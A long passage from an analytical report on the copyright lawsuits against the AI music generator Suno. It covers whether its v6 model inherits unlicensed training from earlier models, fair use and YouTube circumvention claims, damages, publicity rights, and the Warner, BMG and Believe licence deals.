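The old system could also have helped Suno describe the new recordings. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that Suno trains its models to take in lyrics and style cues, so the training recordings need that information attached. Warner could supply lyrics and credits, but a person or software still has to note that a track is upbeat and has a slide guitar. Suno may have done this with tagging software trained on the disputed recordings.

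Such software would use words, without any musical notes, to pass on a sense of what counts as blues or what makes a song upbeat. There is no evidence that Suno did this, and if it did, the labels would have trouble finding any of their protected expression in the result.

The one contribution from its earlier models that Suno openly acknowledges is know-how. Its engineers learned which designs work, how long to train them and which faults annoy users. That knowledge contains no recordings, but Suno gained it using music it hadn't paid for. A competitor that insisted on licences first would have had to pay for the music before running the same experiments. This supports the labels' complaint that v6 has an unfair head start more than their claim that v6 contains their work.

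By Suno's own account, v6 benefited from the earlier models. If only scores, descriptions and know-how passed from them to v6, the commercial benefit would be large, but v6 would contain almost nothing recognisable from Universal's and Sony's recordings. The laundering claim is much stronger if Suno trained the generator on old songs, either as ordinary training audio or through direct preference optimisation.

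### Tracing a song to its training data

Listening to v6 won't show which of these happened. Music Business Worldwide reports that Suno, in its answer to the first suit, denied that similarities between its songs and the labels' recordings "betray" what its models were trained on. For v6, similarity is weak evidence, because a song that resembles a Universal hit could reflect a Warner artist's cover of it, a generated song from an older model, or the conventions of the genre.

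Researchers who work on training-data attribution try to measure cause instead. In principle, the influence of one training song i on an output y is the difference between

log p(y | all the training data) and log p(y | all the training data except i).

If the difference is positive, the training song made the output more likely. Calculating the difference exactly would mean retraining the model without each song in turn, which is impractical with a large collection. Koh and Liang, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), showed how to estimate the effect without retraining.

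Choi and colleagues tested a different shortcut on a music generator in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (2025). They made the model unlearn a song it had generated, then looked for the training recordings it had become worse at predicting. Most of the team worked at Sony AI, a sister company of one of the labels suing Suno. The method requires access to the model and its training data, which outsiders don't have for v6.

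A generated song in the training data makes tracing harder still. If an analyst attributes 2% of a v6 song to one v5 song, and 1% of that v5 song to a Universal recording, then as a crude estimate the recording accounts for 0.02% of the v6 song through the v5 song. The analyst would need the retired v5 and its training data to calculate even that, because an analysis of v6 alone would stop at the generated song.

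Small contributions can still leave detectable traces. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski et al., 2023) showed that a distilled model alone can sometimes reveal whether a particular example was in its teacher's training data. This means distillation doesn't reliably erase such traces, but the paper didn't test music generators, so it doesn't show that anyone could find them in v6.

### What an audit would need to examine

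An audit could partly rely on audio fingerprinting, which the labels have already used to search the earlier models' training data. The same search of v6's files would test Brody's statement that they include nothing from Universal or Sony. It would not test the laundering claim, because a generated song is a new recording and wouldn't match anything in the labels' catalogues.

An auditor looking for generated songs would have to compare the training files with Suno's archive of its models' output. Suno has committed to watermarking and fingerprinting technology, which may make recent songs easier to identify than those from 2023 or 2024.

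The auditor would also need the training code and logs to check whether v6 started from random parameters, what data Suno used to train its codec and any scoring network, where the descriptions of the recordings came from, and whether the generator itself was trained on pairs of old songs. Because Suno has been adding partners' music since the launch, the auditor would have to check each version separately.

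The most informative experiment would be to train two small versions of v6, one with everything Suno took from its earlier models and one without the preference data or any generated songs. The difference in quality would show how much that data improves v6, although both versions would still draw on the engineers' know-how.

Outsiders could run a simpler test, similar to GEMA's, by choosing Universal songs that no Warner, BMG or Believe artist has recorded, entering the lyrics into v6 many times and checking the output for the original melodies. Several close matches would be hard to explain by licensed recordings alone. Finding none would prove little, since Suno may block well-known lyrics. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

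A full audit will probably have to come through the courts. The blog AI Musicpreneur reports that Suno has fought to keep secret even the number of audio files it copied to train its earlier models. An independent expert could keep such figures confidential and still report whether the generator had trained on songs generated by the older models.

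## What the courts are being asked to decide

By early December 2026, no American court had ruled on whether Suno could lawfully train its earlier models on copyrighted recordings without permission. The major labels' case in Boston is the furthest along, but a ruling on that question is unlikely before the second half of 2027. Suno has admitted enough of the facts that the argument is now mostly about the law.

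### The Boston case so far

In June 2024, the labels sued Suno, accusing it of copying recordings to train its models and listing 560 as examples. Suno responded that August that any copying was fair use. Warner has since settled, but Universal and Sony are continuing the case.

The case grew during discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. Suno disclosed its YouTube downloads then. In September 2025, weeks after the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, the labels asked to add a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. They later asked to add 61,026 recordings.

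Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV ruled on both requests on 18 August 2026. He allowed the YouTube claim but refused the extra recordings. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*, he wrote that "the magnitude of the alleged infringement is not a defense". But he also wrote that so many new works would complicate and delay the case, and that Suno was entitled to a timely ruling on fair use. He noted that the labels could sue separately over the other recordings.

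They did so on 18 September, in a complaint covering 60,202 recordings, and added the allegation that v6 inherits the older models' infringement. The new case also went to Saylor. In October, Suno answered with much the same defences, then asked him to pause the case until he rules on fair use in the first one. PayAuthors reports that Suno cited Saylor's August order, in which he said a parallel case could wait for that ruling. The request therefore has a good chance, though nobody appears to have reported a decision on it.

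Pausing the second case would help Suno, because that case multiplies the possible damages by more than 100 and would require Suno to argue about who owns each recording. Suno says the two cases share the same claims, facts and defences. That is largely true of the earlier models, but the labels filed their last complaint in the first case before v6 came out, so a ruling in that case won't resolve their claims about v6.

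The first case keeps being delayed. In December 2025, the deadline for motions asking the judge to decide without a trial was 14 August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025). The deadline is now 22 June 2027, and the first expert reports are due on 28 January.

### What two judges have said about training

American judges decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. No formula sets how much each one counts. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled within days of each other that training AI on books was fair use on the evidence before them. They disagreed about market harm, the factor that matters most for music.

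In Bartz v. Anthropic, a group of authors sued the maker of the chatbot Claude. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* reports that Judge William Alsup called the use of their books to train Claude "spectacularly" transformative because its output did not resemble them. A transformative use gives a work a new purpose or character instead of substituting for it. But Alsup held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download millions of pirated books and keep them in a permanent library, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion.

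Alsup treated the training and the library as separate uses. He found the training fair, but would not let it excuse downloading and keeping pirated copies. To benefit from his ruling, the labels therefore have to show that Suno's downloads were themselves unlawful. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) summarises the ruling, not quite accurately, as permitting training only when a company starts with legitimate copies.

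The labels call stream ripping a notorious form of piracy, so the YouTube claim matters to the fair use argument as well as on its own. Suno can reply that YouTube is not a pirate site, since anyone can listen to licensed music there for free.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta because the authors who sued had offered no meaningful evidence that its AI harmed sales of their books. But he wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases, because AI can flood a market with competing works even if none of them copies anything. Lawyers call this market dilution. Alsup had rejected a similar complaint by likening it to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write produces more competing authors, but Chhabria thought the comparison was poor.

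The US Copyright Office had taken a view close to Chhabria's in a pre-publication report that May. Saylor doesn't have to follow the Copyright Office or either judge. But Universal and Sony have had a long time to gather the evidence that Chhabria found missing.

### The four factors applied to music

Suno's argument about the purpose of the use relies on the fact that nobody listened to the training copies. Suno (2026) describes training as "a back-end technological process, invisible to the public" that leads to "an ultimately non-infringing new product". Courts have accepted hidden copying before. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the game maker Accolade copy Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Accolade's games competed with Sega's, so this is quite a good precedent for Suno.

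The labels can answer that Accolade wanted technical information that copyright doesn't protect, whereas Suno wanted to learn what makes recordings appealing. UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Suno's songs serve the same purpose as the recordings it copied and replace them. The Supreme Court strengthened this kind of argument in 2023. It held that Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, licensed to a magazine, served much the same purpose as the photograph it was based on, and that his new style was not enough to tip this factor in his foundation's favour.

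Shulman's account of Suno as creative entertainment helps the company here. If people mostly generate songs for the fun of making them, the product is closer to a game than to a record. But the labels point out that paying subscribers may also release their songs on Spotify and Apple Music, where the songs can compete with records.

The nature of the copyrighted work, one of the fair use factors, favours the labels because music is among the most creative kinds of work that copyright protects. Suno can argue that it sought only patterns that nobody owns, but this factor seldom decides a case.

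As for the amount taken, Suno copied a vast number of whole recordings. It can argue that a model can't learn from excerpts how songs are built. An appeals court accepted similar reasoning in 2015, when it let Google scan entire books for a search service that displayed only snippets. The court judged the amount taken by how much of each book reached the public. By that standard, Suno's position depends partly on how often its models reproduce something recognisable.

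The labels used Suno to generate an imitation of "Johnny B. Goode", but they do not currently claim that Suno's songs infringe their recordings. The likely reason is that American copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds themselves, so anyone may imitate them by making new ones. A tribute band can copy a famous record in every detail without infringing the recording, though it may need a licence for the composition. The labels have kept the option of claiming that Suno's songs infringe their recordings if discovery shows that the songs "directly or indirectly recapture portions" of them.

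The labels have most to gain on market harm, where they make two arguments. The first is that Suno deprived them of licence fees. According to Schwarzkopp, their September complaint cites Suno's deals with Warner, BMG and Believe as proof that a market for such licences exists. Both California judges rejected this kind of argument from book authors as circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law entitled them to charge one. The same objection applies to the labels, even though music licensing is a more developed market and Suno now buys licences in it.

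Chief product officer Jack Brody seems to have had this argument in mind at the v6 launch. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026), he said it was wrong to think of the partnerships "as acquiring the data to train our models", and described them as a way to build new products. If he is right, the deals are weaker evidence of the price of training data, which is convenient for Suno.

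The labels' other argument is dilution. A service that makes millions of songs a day can compete with human musicians far faster than a model that learned from novels can compete with novelists. But Universal has undercut its own case. National Law Review reports that Michael Nash, a senior Universal executive, told investors there was "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue for UMG" in its revenue, and that he expected the same in future. Suno's lawyers will surely quote him. However, courts also consider what would happen if the practice became widespread, and harm could reach less famous musicians before it showed up in Universal's accounts.

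Suno also has an argument that defendants in the book cases lacked. Since American law lets anyone imitate a recording, Suno can argue that the law meant to allow competition from new songs that merely sound similar. The labels can reply that the law lets people imitate a record by performing it, which is different from copying an entire catalogue to build a machine that does the imitating. If Saylor takes Alsup's view of competition, Suno will probably win on the infringement claims. If he takes Chhabria's, much will depend on expert evidence about the music market.

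### The separate claim over YouTube

Suno could win on fair use and still lose part of the case. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. In Music Business Worldwide's *Labels fire back at Suno’s attempt to dismiss YouTube stream-ripping claims*, the labels' lawyers argue that "the violation lies in the circumvention, not the reason for it." Suno's lawyers called the circumvention claim a gambit to get round fair use.

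Suno's main defence rests on the Act's distinction between locks that control access to a work and locks that only prevent copying. The Act forbids people to break an access lock, but for a copying lock it forbids only trading in tools made to break it. Suno says YouTube's rolling cipher, which disguises the address of each audio file, is only a copying lock, because anyone can already listen to the songs for free.

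Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, tested this against earlier cases. Film studios encrypt DVDs, and licensed players decode them. A court held that a company broke the law by decrypting DVDs with other software, even though it had bought the discs. But a lock on the back door doesn't control access to a house whose front door has no lock. And a company that used someone else's password without permission did not circumvent anything, because it went through the lock in the normal way.

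Suno argues that YouTube doesn't control access to its songs because anyone can play them. Saylor was not persuaded, at least on the labels' version of the facts. If YouTube's own player has to decode a hidden address before it can play a song, then the encoding controls access for every listener, even though the player decodes it for them. He observed that, on Suno's reasoning, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if studios gave away a free player with every disc.

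Saylor left open whether the player really has to decode the address and how YT-DLP, the program Suno used, gets to the file. Suno's conduct looks more like using the borrowed password if the program uses a key that YouTube issues, but the labels have a strong claim if it bypasses the cipher. Saylor thought the truth might lie in between, and he ruled only that the claim is plausible. Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York had already let Sony bring the same claim against Udio in April, and he also said he needed more facts.

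Suno also argues that the labels have no right to bring the circumvention claim. The Act lets a person "injured" by the circumvention sue, and federal courts hear cases only from plaintiffs who have suffered a real injury. Music Business Worldwide reports that Suno denies the labels meet either requirement. Its argument is presumably that YouTube built the cipher and operates the service, so any injury from bypassing it was YouTube's.

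The labels seem to have the stronger argument here. The Act defines circumvention as getting past a measure "without the authority of the copyright owner", which suggests that its drafters had owners like the labels in mind. Labels are paid for streams, so they can also lose money when someone takes a file instead of streaming it. But if Suno is right, the labels lose only the circumvention claim, and the copying claims go ahead.

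### The misuse defence

Suno, in turn, accuses the labels of copyright misuse. A court can refuse to enforce a copyright while its owner is using it to control something the copyright doesn't cover. The owner keeps the copyright and can enforce it again once the misuse ends.

In both of its answers to the first suit, Suno alleged that the labels were extending "an unlawful monopoly" over music. In the 2024 answer, it said more bluntly that what the labels "really don't want is competition". Its most concrete accusation concerns the labels' licences, many of which forbid AI training. According to 404 Media's *AI music generator Suno admits it was trained on essentially all music*, Suno called this an attempt to "strong-arm music users into categorically avoiding artificial intelligence products".

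This looks like one of Suno's weaker defences. A licence normally permits some uses and excludes others, and choosing which uses to permit is most of what a copyright owner does. Universal has since licensed its music to Udio, so it is hardly trying to keep its music from all AI companies. Suno's defence would be stronger with evidence that the labels agreed among themselves to shut AI companies out, but no such evidence seems to have become public.

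### What Suno could owe

A copyright owner in the US can ask for statutory damages, normally $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, without proving any loss. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, meaning the infringer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly ignored the risk. The minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to think it was doing anything wrong, and Suno claims it had none. Each act of circumvention carries separate damages of up to $2,500.

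| Basis for damages | Per recording | First suit (560) | Second suit (60,202) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for innocent infringement | $200 | $112,000 | $12 million |
| Normal minimum | $750 | $420,000 | $45 million |
| Normal maximum | $30,000 | $16.8 million | $1.81 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $84 million | $9.03 billion |
| Maximum for circumvention, one act each | $2,500 | $1.4 million | $151 million |

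The $9.03 billion figure is well above Suno's $5.4 billion valuation, but it is an upper limit. To reach it, the labels would have to prove ownership and infringement of every recording, show that all the infringement was wilful, and persuade a jury to award the maximum each time. Suno can argue that it reasonably believed training was fair use, and it can now cite two judges who said that training on books was. The $45 million isn't a guaranteed minimum, because if Suno wins on fair use, it owes nothing for copying, though it might still owe damages for circumvention.

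The number of works may also shrink. American law treats a compilation as a single work when calculating these damages, and courts have disagreed about whether that applies to the tracks on an album. If all 60,202 recordings came from ten-track albums and each album counted once, the maximum would fall to about $903 million. Suno also disputes the labels' copyright registrations and argues that some claims were filed too late. The circumvention figure assumes one act of circumvention per recording, which nobody has established.

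Anthropic's settlement is a more realistic yardstick. AI Law Wiki's *News April 06 2026* (2026) puts it at roughly $3,000 a book. At that rate, the second suit would cost Suno about $181 million, less than half of what it raised in June 2026. This isn't a forecast, because Anthropic settled over pirated books after losing on that issue, and Suno has not lost on anything comparable in the US. But it suggests that the $9 billion figure matters mainly as pressure on Suno to settle, which Complete Music Update says is what the labels hoped it would be.

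### How the Munich court approached it

On 31 July 2026, Munich Regional Court I largely upheld GEMA's claims against Suno, as Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports. GEMA had asked for an order to stop the infringement, for disclosure and for damages. Its case covered only six songs, which the judges found Suno's models had memorised.

Germany has no general fair use defence. Its copyright law lists specific exceptions, and any other copying needs permission, however useful the result. The most relevant exception lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them for patterns, unless the owner has reserved that right. A model that can reproduce a song raises the further question of whether the model still contains that song. If it does, the developer has kept a copy, which goes beyond analysis. The same court found in November 2025 that OpenAI's models had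 memorised song lyrics, and that decision is under appeal.

Six songs were enough for GEMA's case, and it did not need to prove that Suno had harmed the market for them. In the Boston case, memorisation is just one piece of evidence about whether Suno's use was fair.

The German judges also considered the training, which took place in the US. Copyright law generally applies country by country, so they had to apply American law to it, and according to Schwarzkopp they rejected fair use. GEMA says no European court had previously ruled on AI training in the US. It also presents the decision as a general rule, saying the court confirmed that AI companies need its licences even under American law, but the dispute concerned one company and six songs. Saylor can ignore a German court's reading of American law and probably will.

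Suno disagreed with the judgment and said it would consider its options, including an appeal, but nobody appears to have reported one. A losing party in Germany normally has a month to appeal after receiving the written judgment, so by December Suno had probably either appealed without announcing it or accepted the result.

### Songwriters, suppliers and other countries

Two more collecting societies have sued Suno since GEMA did. Denmark's Koda sued in Copenhagen in November 2025, and Canada's SOCAN sued in the Federal Court on 2 September 2026. Danish judges will apply much the same European rules on data analysis as the Munich court. Canada allows "fair dealing", but only for listed purposes such as research and private study. Suno could therefore win in Boston and still need licences to operate in these countries.

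American music publishers are suing over compositions, so the rule that lets anyone imitate a recording doesn't block their claims. A generated song with the same melody can infringe a composition even if every sound in it is new. Round Hill Music sued in August and also named Bright Data, the company whose proxies appear in Suno's leaked code. If the claim against Bright Data succeeds, companies that help AI developers collect music will have to worry about what their customers take. Round Hill says its damages could approach or exceed $1 billion and that it does not intend to settle. Plaintiffs often say that, but if Round Hill holds to it, it could force a ruling, while Suno's other opponents might settle in exchange for a licence.

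Reservoir's October suit over 1,050 compositions adds a claim that Suno removed copyright management information, such as a song's title and its songwriters' names. According to PayAuthors, press reports put the damages at about $186 million. That matches the legal maximums for one violation of each kind per song: $150,000 for infringement, $25,000 for removing the information and $2,500 for circumvention. Reservoir sued in California, so another judge could view fair use differently from Saylor.

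Chen (2026) reports in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* that companies that own rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music had also sued Suno by 8 November. In *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the examples of allegedly infringing songs in both complaints compelling, but thinks a court still needs to scrutinise the claims about where Suno got its data and whether it acted deliberately.

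Independent musicians led by the country artist Tony Justice have their own proposed class action before Saylor. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Suno argued that the musicians had to identify which generated songs copied theirs, according to MLex's *Suno narrows AI music claims in US* (2026). Saylor let their copyright and circumvention claims proceed anyway on 20 August. He dismissed only a claim under Tennessee consumer law, and Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) notes that the musicians said they had cited that law by mistake.

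### Names and voices

Jason Isbell and the other musicians in his proposed class action are suing Suno under the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity and varies from state to state, and under an Illinois law that requires consent before a company collects someone's voiceprint. Neither claim depends on copyright, so Suno could lose this case even if it wins every fair use argument.

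The licences behind v6 may not help Suno here either. A label can license a recording it owns, but the musicians argue that such a licence doesn't cover the performer's identity. In their new complaint, reported by Houghton, they say v6 still accepts their names in prompts. They say that using the name "Franz Nicolay" produced accordion-led folk-punk, and that using "Willie Colón" produced salsa with trombones and lyrics containing his name, including the accent mark.

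Suno says its current models turn an artist's name into a general description of musical characteristics. The Nicolay result is consistent with that, because "accordion-led folk-punk" is the sort of description such a system might substitute. The Colón result is harder to explain, since the name evidently reached the lyrics.

Neither example, as reported, shows that v6 copied a voice, which matters because publicity rights protect identity much more clearly than style. In 1988 an appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford after its advertising agency hired a singer to imitate her, but Ford had wanted her distinctive voice, and nobody can own a style such as salsa with trombones. It is also unclear whether a model that has learned to sound like someone has collected a voiceprint under the Illinois law. Suno may argue that federal copyright law overrides the state claims, as it did with the Tennessee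 claim in the Justice case.

Suno first asked the court to dismiss the case partly because, it argued, the original four plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live, or on behalf of dead artists. The Chicks and 15 others joined the suit on 24 November. The new plaintiffs included living musicians from ten more states and the estates of Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. The next day Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion in light of the new complaint, apparently because the motion addressed the complaint it had replaced. Houghton treats the denial as a sign that prompting with artists' names is becoming a serious legal liability, but Suno can file another motion, and no judge has yet ruled on whether the musicians' claims are valid.

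## What the licences allow and who gets paid

Warner, BMG and Believe have licensed music to Suno, but none has published its contract. Press releases, executives' remarks and Suno's terms of service give a fairly detailed picture of what users may do with their songs. Much less is public about what musicians will earn.

### The Warner settlement

Warner and Suno settled on 25 November 2025. In the announcement, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, said AI helps artists when companies commit to licensed models, reflect the value of music on and off their platforms, and let artists and songwriters opt in before anyone uses their names, voices or compositions in new AI songs (Warner Music Group, 2025).

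Suno promised to launch licensed models in 2026 and then retire the existing ones. It did so on 9 September, more than nine months after the settlement. In the meantime it kept charging for its older models and released another, v5.5, in March. The Financial Times reported in April that the partnership had made minimal progress, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno’s licensing talks with major labels in limbo with ‘no path forward’* (2026). It isn't publicly known whether Suno paid Warner for those months. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, has said only that partners get a share of revenue from launch day onward.

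Retiring a model stops people from generating new songs with it but doesn't affect the songs they already have. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* says users can still extend, cover or remix old songs with the new models. A tune generated by v5 can therefore reappear in a v6 song.

Under the opt-in, Warner promised artists and songwriters "full control" only over the use of their identities, including their voices, and their compositions in new AI songs. As worded, the promise doesn't cover recordings or training, so it lets a singer stop fans from generating songs in the singer's voice but doesn't let the singer keep their records out of v6's training data. Warner may have asked its artists about training privately, but it hasn't said so.

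Suno also agreed to restrict downloads. The announcement said that free users would eventually lose them and that subscribers would get a monthly allowance, with the option to buy more. In August, Suno decided instead to give free accounts seven trial downloads in total.

Finally, Suno bought Songkick, a service that helps people find concerts, from Warner. The companies said that combining it with Suno would bring artists and fans closer together. The sale makes the settlement harder to value, because any leaked total would include the price of Songkick as well as payment for past copying and for future use of Warner's music.

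### BMG and Believe

BMG signed with Suno on 12 August 2026, although it had never sued the company. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with BMG* reports that the agreement covers both recordings and compositions and settles Suno's past use of them. BMG says it will compensate artists and songwriters for past as well as future training, according to MusicRadar's *AI's ties to major labels deepen as Suno strikes licensing deal*. The settlement doesn't necessarily contradict Suno's continuing argument in court that it needed no permission for its earlier training, since a company may pay to avoid a lawsuit even if it doesn't expect to lose.

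BMG made artists a stronger promise than Warner did. It said Suno gets a licence only for the music of artists who choose to participate, so if an artist declines, their music should stay out of both the training data and any remixing product.

Believe followed on 8 September. This was a bigger change of position, because on 30 April it had begun automatically blocking songs made with what it called "pirate studios", including Suno. Chief executive Denis Ladegaillerie said in Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks* that Believe's detection software was 99% reliable and could identify which model had produced a song. He thought the biggest rights holders were unlikely ever to license Suno's existing models, so songs made with those models would stay illegal "for the foreseeable future". He said distributors who accepted such songs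 were creating a "litigation time bomb".

Four months later, Believe agreed to distribute songs made with v6, attributing the change to "the progress achieved in recent months for artists" (Believe, 2026). This was only a partial reversal, because Ladegaillerie had said in April that he liked generators that allow downloads, provided they license their training music and pay artists for it. The deal also excludes songs from Suno's older models (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe*, 2026).

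Believe now treats Suno as licensed, while Universal and Sony are still suing it, partly over v6. The distinction between old and new songs may also be hard to maintain. If a subscriber uses v6 to cover a song made with v5, the cover comes from the approved model even though its tune does not.

### Training on music and remixing an artist

Suno still blocks requests for a song in the likeness of a known artist, Brody told Axios. News reports can obscure this because they often merge two uses of licensed music. KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*, for example, says v6 lets users generate music "inspired by licensed music of participating artists", from which a reader could easily conclude that fans can already make songs with a chosen Warner singer.

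Suno's partners have announced separate arrangements for two uses of music. One is training, which uses a catalogue to teach the model about music in general, and no artist's name needs to appear in the result. The other is a product in which fans knowingly work with a particular artist's songs or voice.

| | Training the model | Fans using a named artist's songs or voice |
|---|---|---|
| Who agrees at Warner | Warner, which chose the music | Each artist or songwriter |
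| Who agrees at BMG | Participating artists and songwriters | Participating artists and songwriters |
| Who agrees at Believe | Participating artists and labels | Artists and labels, in a separate choice |
| Who is paid | Rights holders, who decide how to share the money | Participating artists, on unpublished terms |
| Status at the v6 launch | Under way with Warner's music, with BMG's and Believe's being added | In development |

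The Warner entry for training is based on Brody's account in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG* (2026). At Believe, who decides depends largely on who owns the recordings. Musicians who release their own work through TuneCore usually own it and can decide for themselves, but a small label that Believe distributes may make the decision for the musicians signed to it.

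None of the three companies appears to have said whether an artist can withdraw later. A company could easily remove a singer from a remixing product, but consent to training is much harder to take back because removing the influence of the singer's recordings from v6 would probably mean retraining the model.

Suppose a fan wants to turn a Warner singer's ballad into a country duet with the singer's voice. Suno would need permission from Warner for the recording, from the singer for the voice and from the songwriters for the composition. If one of the songwriters is signed to Universal's publishing arm, Warner can't give that last permission. This may be partly why Brody calls the artist products "phase two".

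Brody told Music Business Worldwide that Suno regards an ordinary generated song as an original creation in which its licensing partners have no claim. He said ownership rights would be different for songs derived from an artist's work, but didn't say how.

Ali Gatie already does something similar on a small scale by letting fans remix his songs on Suno. He told Axios that it would be a great benefit for artists "if there is a way to monetize it", which suggests he wasn't yet earning money from the remixes.

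### What a share of Suno's revenue could pay

In February 2026, Suno's revenue was running at $300 million a year, or about $150 per subscriber, which is consistent with its prices. The Pro plan costs $8 to $10 a month and the Premier plan $24 to $30, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. An average of $12.50 a month would mean that between an eighth and just over a quarter of subscribers have the Premier plan.

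Brody said "a portion of our revenue" goes to partners but wouldn't give the percentage. If it were 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, partners would get $30 million a year, or $1.25 a month from each subscriber. BMG says it represents more than 3 million songs and recordings, and Warner's publishing arm has over a million copyrights. Dividing $30 million equally among 4 million works would give each one $7.50 a year. Suno has probably trained on only some of these works, so the average for those it used could be higher.

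An individual artist's payment depends on several more numbers:

payment = R × s × p × a × c

Here R is Suno's revenue, s is the share it gives to partners, p is one partner's part of that share, a is the artist's part of the partner's money, and c is the percentage the artist keeps under their contract. Only R is public, and that figure dates from February.

If s is 10%, Warner's part is 40%, an artist accounts for 0.1% of Warner's money, and the artist keeps 25%, the artist's payment is $3,000 a year. If each of these four unknown numbers could be half or double the value assumed here, the payment could range from $188 to $48,000. An artist who hasn't yet paid back an advance might receive no cash, since labels usually deduct advances from royalties first.

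The artist's part, a, is the hardest number to settle in principle. Streaming services can count plays, but a song from v6 doesn't come with a list of the recordings that shaped it. A label could pay by the number of tracks supplied, which would favour someone with 200 obscure recordings over a star with 20 hits. Paying by popularity on streaming services would do the opposite. The label could also try to estimate each recording's influence on v6's output, but nobody has shown that this works reliably for a commercial generator. Suno has left the problem to rights holders, who Brody said are "responsible for figuring out how to distribute that capital". MusicRadar reported at the launch that neither Warner nor BMG had disclosed its method or what individual creators would get.

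Universal and Sony have tried to obtain the Warner agreement through the courts. In April 2026 Paul Levenson, a magistrate judge in Boston, refused their request, calling the agreement's relevance "marginal" and warning that disclosure could discourage other settlements, as Music Business Worldwide's *Suno fights to keep Warner Music settlement terms away from UMG* reports. Suno had argued that a settlement price reflects a company's fear of losing as well as the market value of the music. Universal and Sony objected that the agreement also licenses future training, and that Warner could have settled its claims without granting that licence.

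They have a good point about the licence, but Suno is right that a price agreed during a lawsuit is an unreliable guide to what the music would otherwise fetch. As a result, musicians can't compare their payments with what Suno pays their label.

### New income, and who receives it

Kyncl claimed that the deal opens a new source of income in a note to Warner's staff, which Axios obtained. He said that artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's subscribers, and that this income would grow as Spotify, Udio and others launched their own AI products.

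He can reasonably argue that the income is new. Subscribers pay Suno for something a streaming subscription doesn't offer, and rights holders received none of that money before the licences began. But the income is still small. Even if BMG received the whole hypothetical $30 million, that would be about 3% of its 2025 revenue of $1.02 billion. Kyncl's larger promise depends on growth and on generated songs not reducing what the same artists earn elsewhere.

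The Next Web objected at the launch that the labels were being paid immediately, while artists would have to wait for a product that did not exist. That is true of the remixing products but less certain for the training money, since Warner can pass some of it on now and Kyncl says it will. Warner has a contract, but artists have to trust Kyncl on how much they will be paid and when.

The American Federation of Musicians, which represents some of the musicians who play on the recordings, sued Universal and Warner in June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno’s BMG licensing deal, download caps, watermarks* (2026). The union says both companies licensed its members' recordings to Udio, and Warner also licensed them to Suno, without paying or crediting the players. It cites a labour agreement that it says requires labels to pay musicians for a new use of a recording.

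Both companies deny that the agreement requires payment for AI use, and Universal argues that it sets no rate for such payment. If they succeed, a guitarist who played on a licensed recording may have no contractual right to any of the money from AI licensing. The case also complicates Universal's criticism of Suno, because Universal insists on permission and payment for its own music and now has to explain why these musicians are owed nothing.

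### Why Universal and Sony have held out

When Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, Udio agreed to become a walled garden, where people can play and share generated songs but can't take them off the platform. It switched off downloads and gave users 48 hours to save the songs they had already made. Warner accepted similar restrictions in its Udio deal in November. Later that month, Warner let Suno keep downloads, so it evidently doesn't insist on walled gardens as a matter of principle.

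Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, argues that fans shouldn't be able to use an artist's music and name to make new versions and then release them on Spotify in competition with the artist. Asked on a Billboard podcast whether this was why Universal had no deal with Suno, he said he had to be careful because of the lawsuit but hinted that it was, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over ‘walled gardens’* (2026).

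Sony has said less in public about its reasons. The Financial Times reported in April that Sony and Universal had both rejected Suno's approach to distributing generated songs. One person involved in the talks said there was "no path forward with the current proposal". Suno replied that it wanted to work with the industry to find new revenue for artists. The second lawsuit, which Universal and Sony filed in September, gives no sign that the talks have improved much since.

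Nash's argument is strongest for remixes. A country version of a Universal hit benefits from the hit's fame, and on Spotify it could take listeners from the original. The argument is weaker for a generated song about washing the dishes, which uses nobody's name or tune. Universal can still object that Suno trained its model on Universal's recordings and that the resulting songs compete with them, but keeping remixes in a walled garden wouldn't settle that objection.

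According to Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with "music industry partners"* (2026), Udio won Universal over by agreeing to replace its general song generator with remixing inside a walled garden, whereas Suno wants to offer that kind of remixing alongside its generator. Adding a remixing product would be comparatively easy for Suno, but getting Universal's licence on Udio's terms would mean giving up most of its present business.

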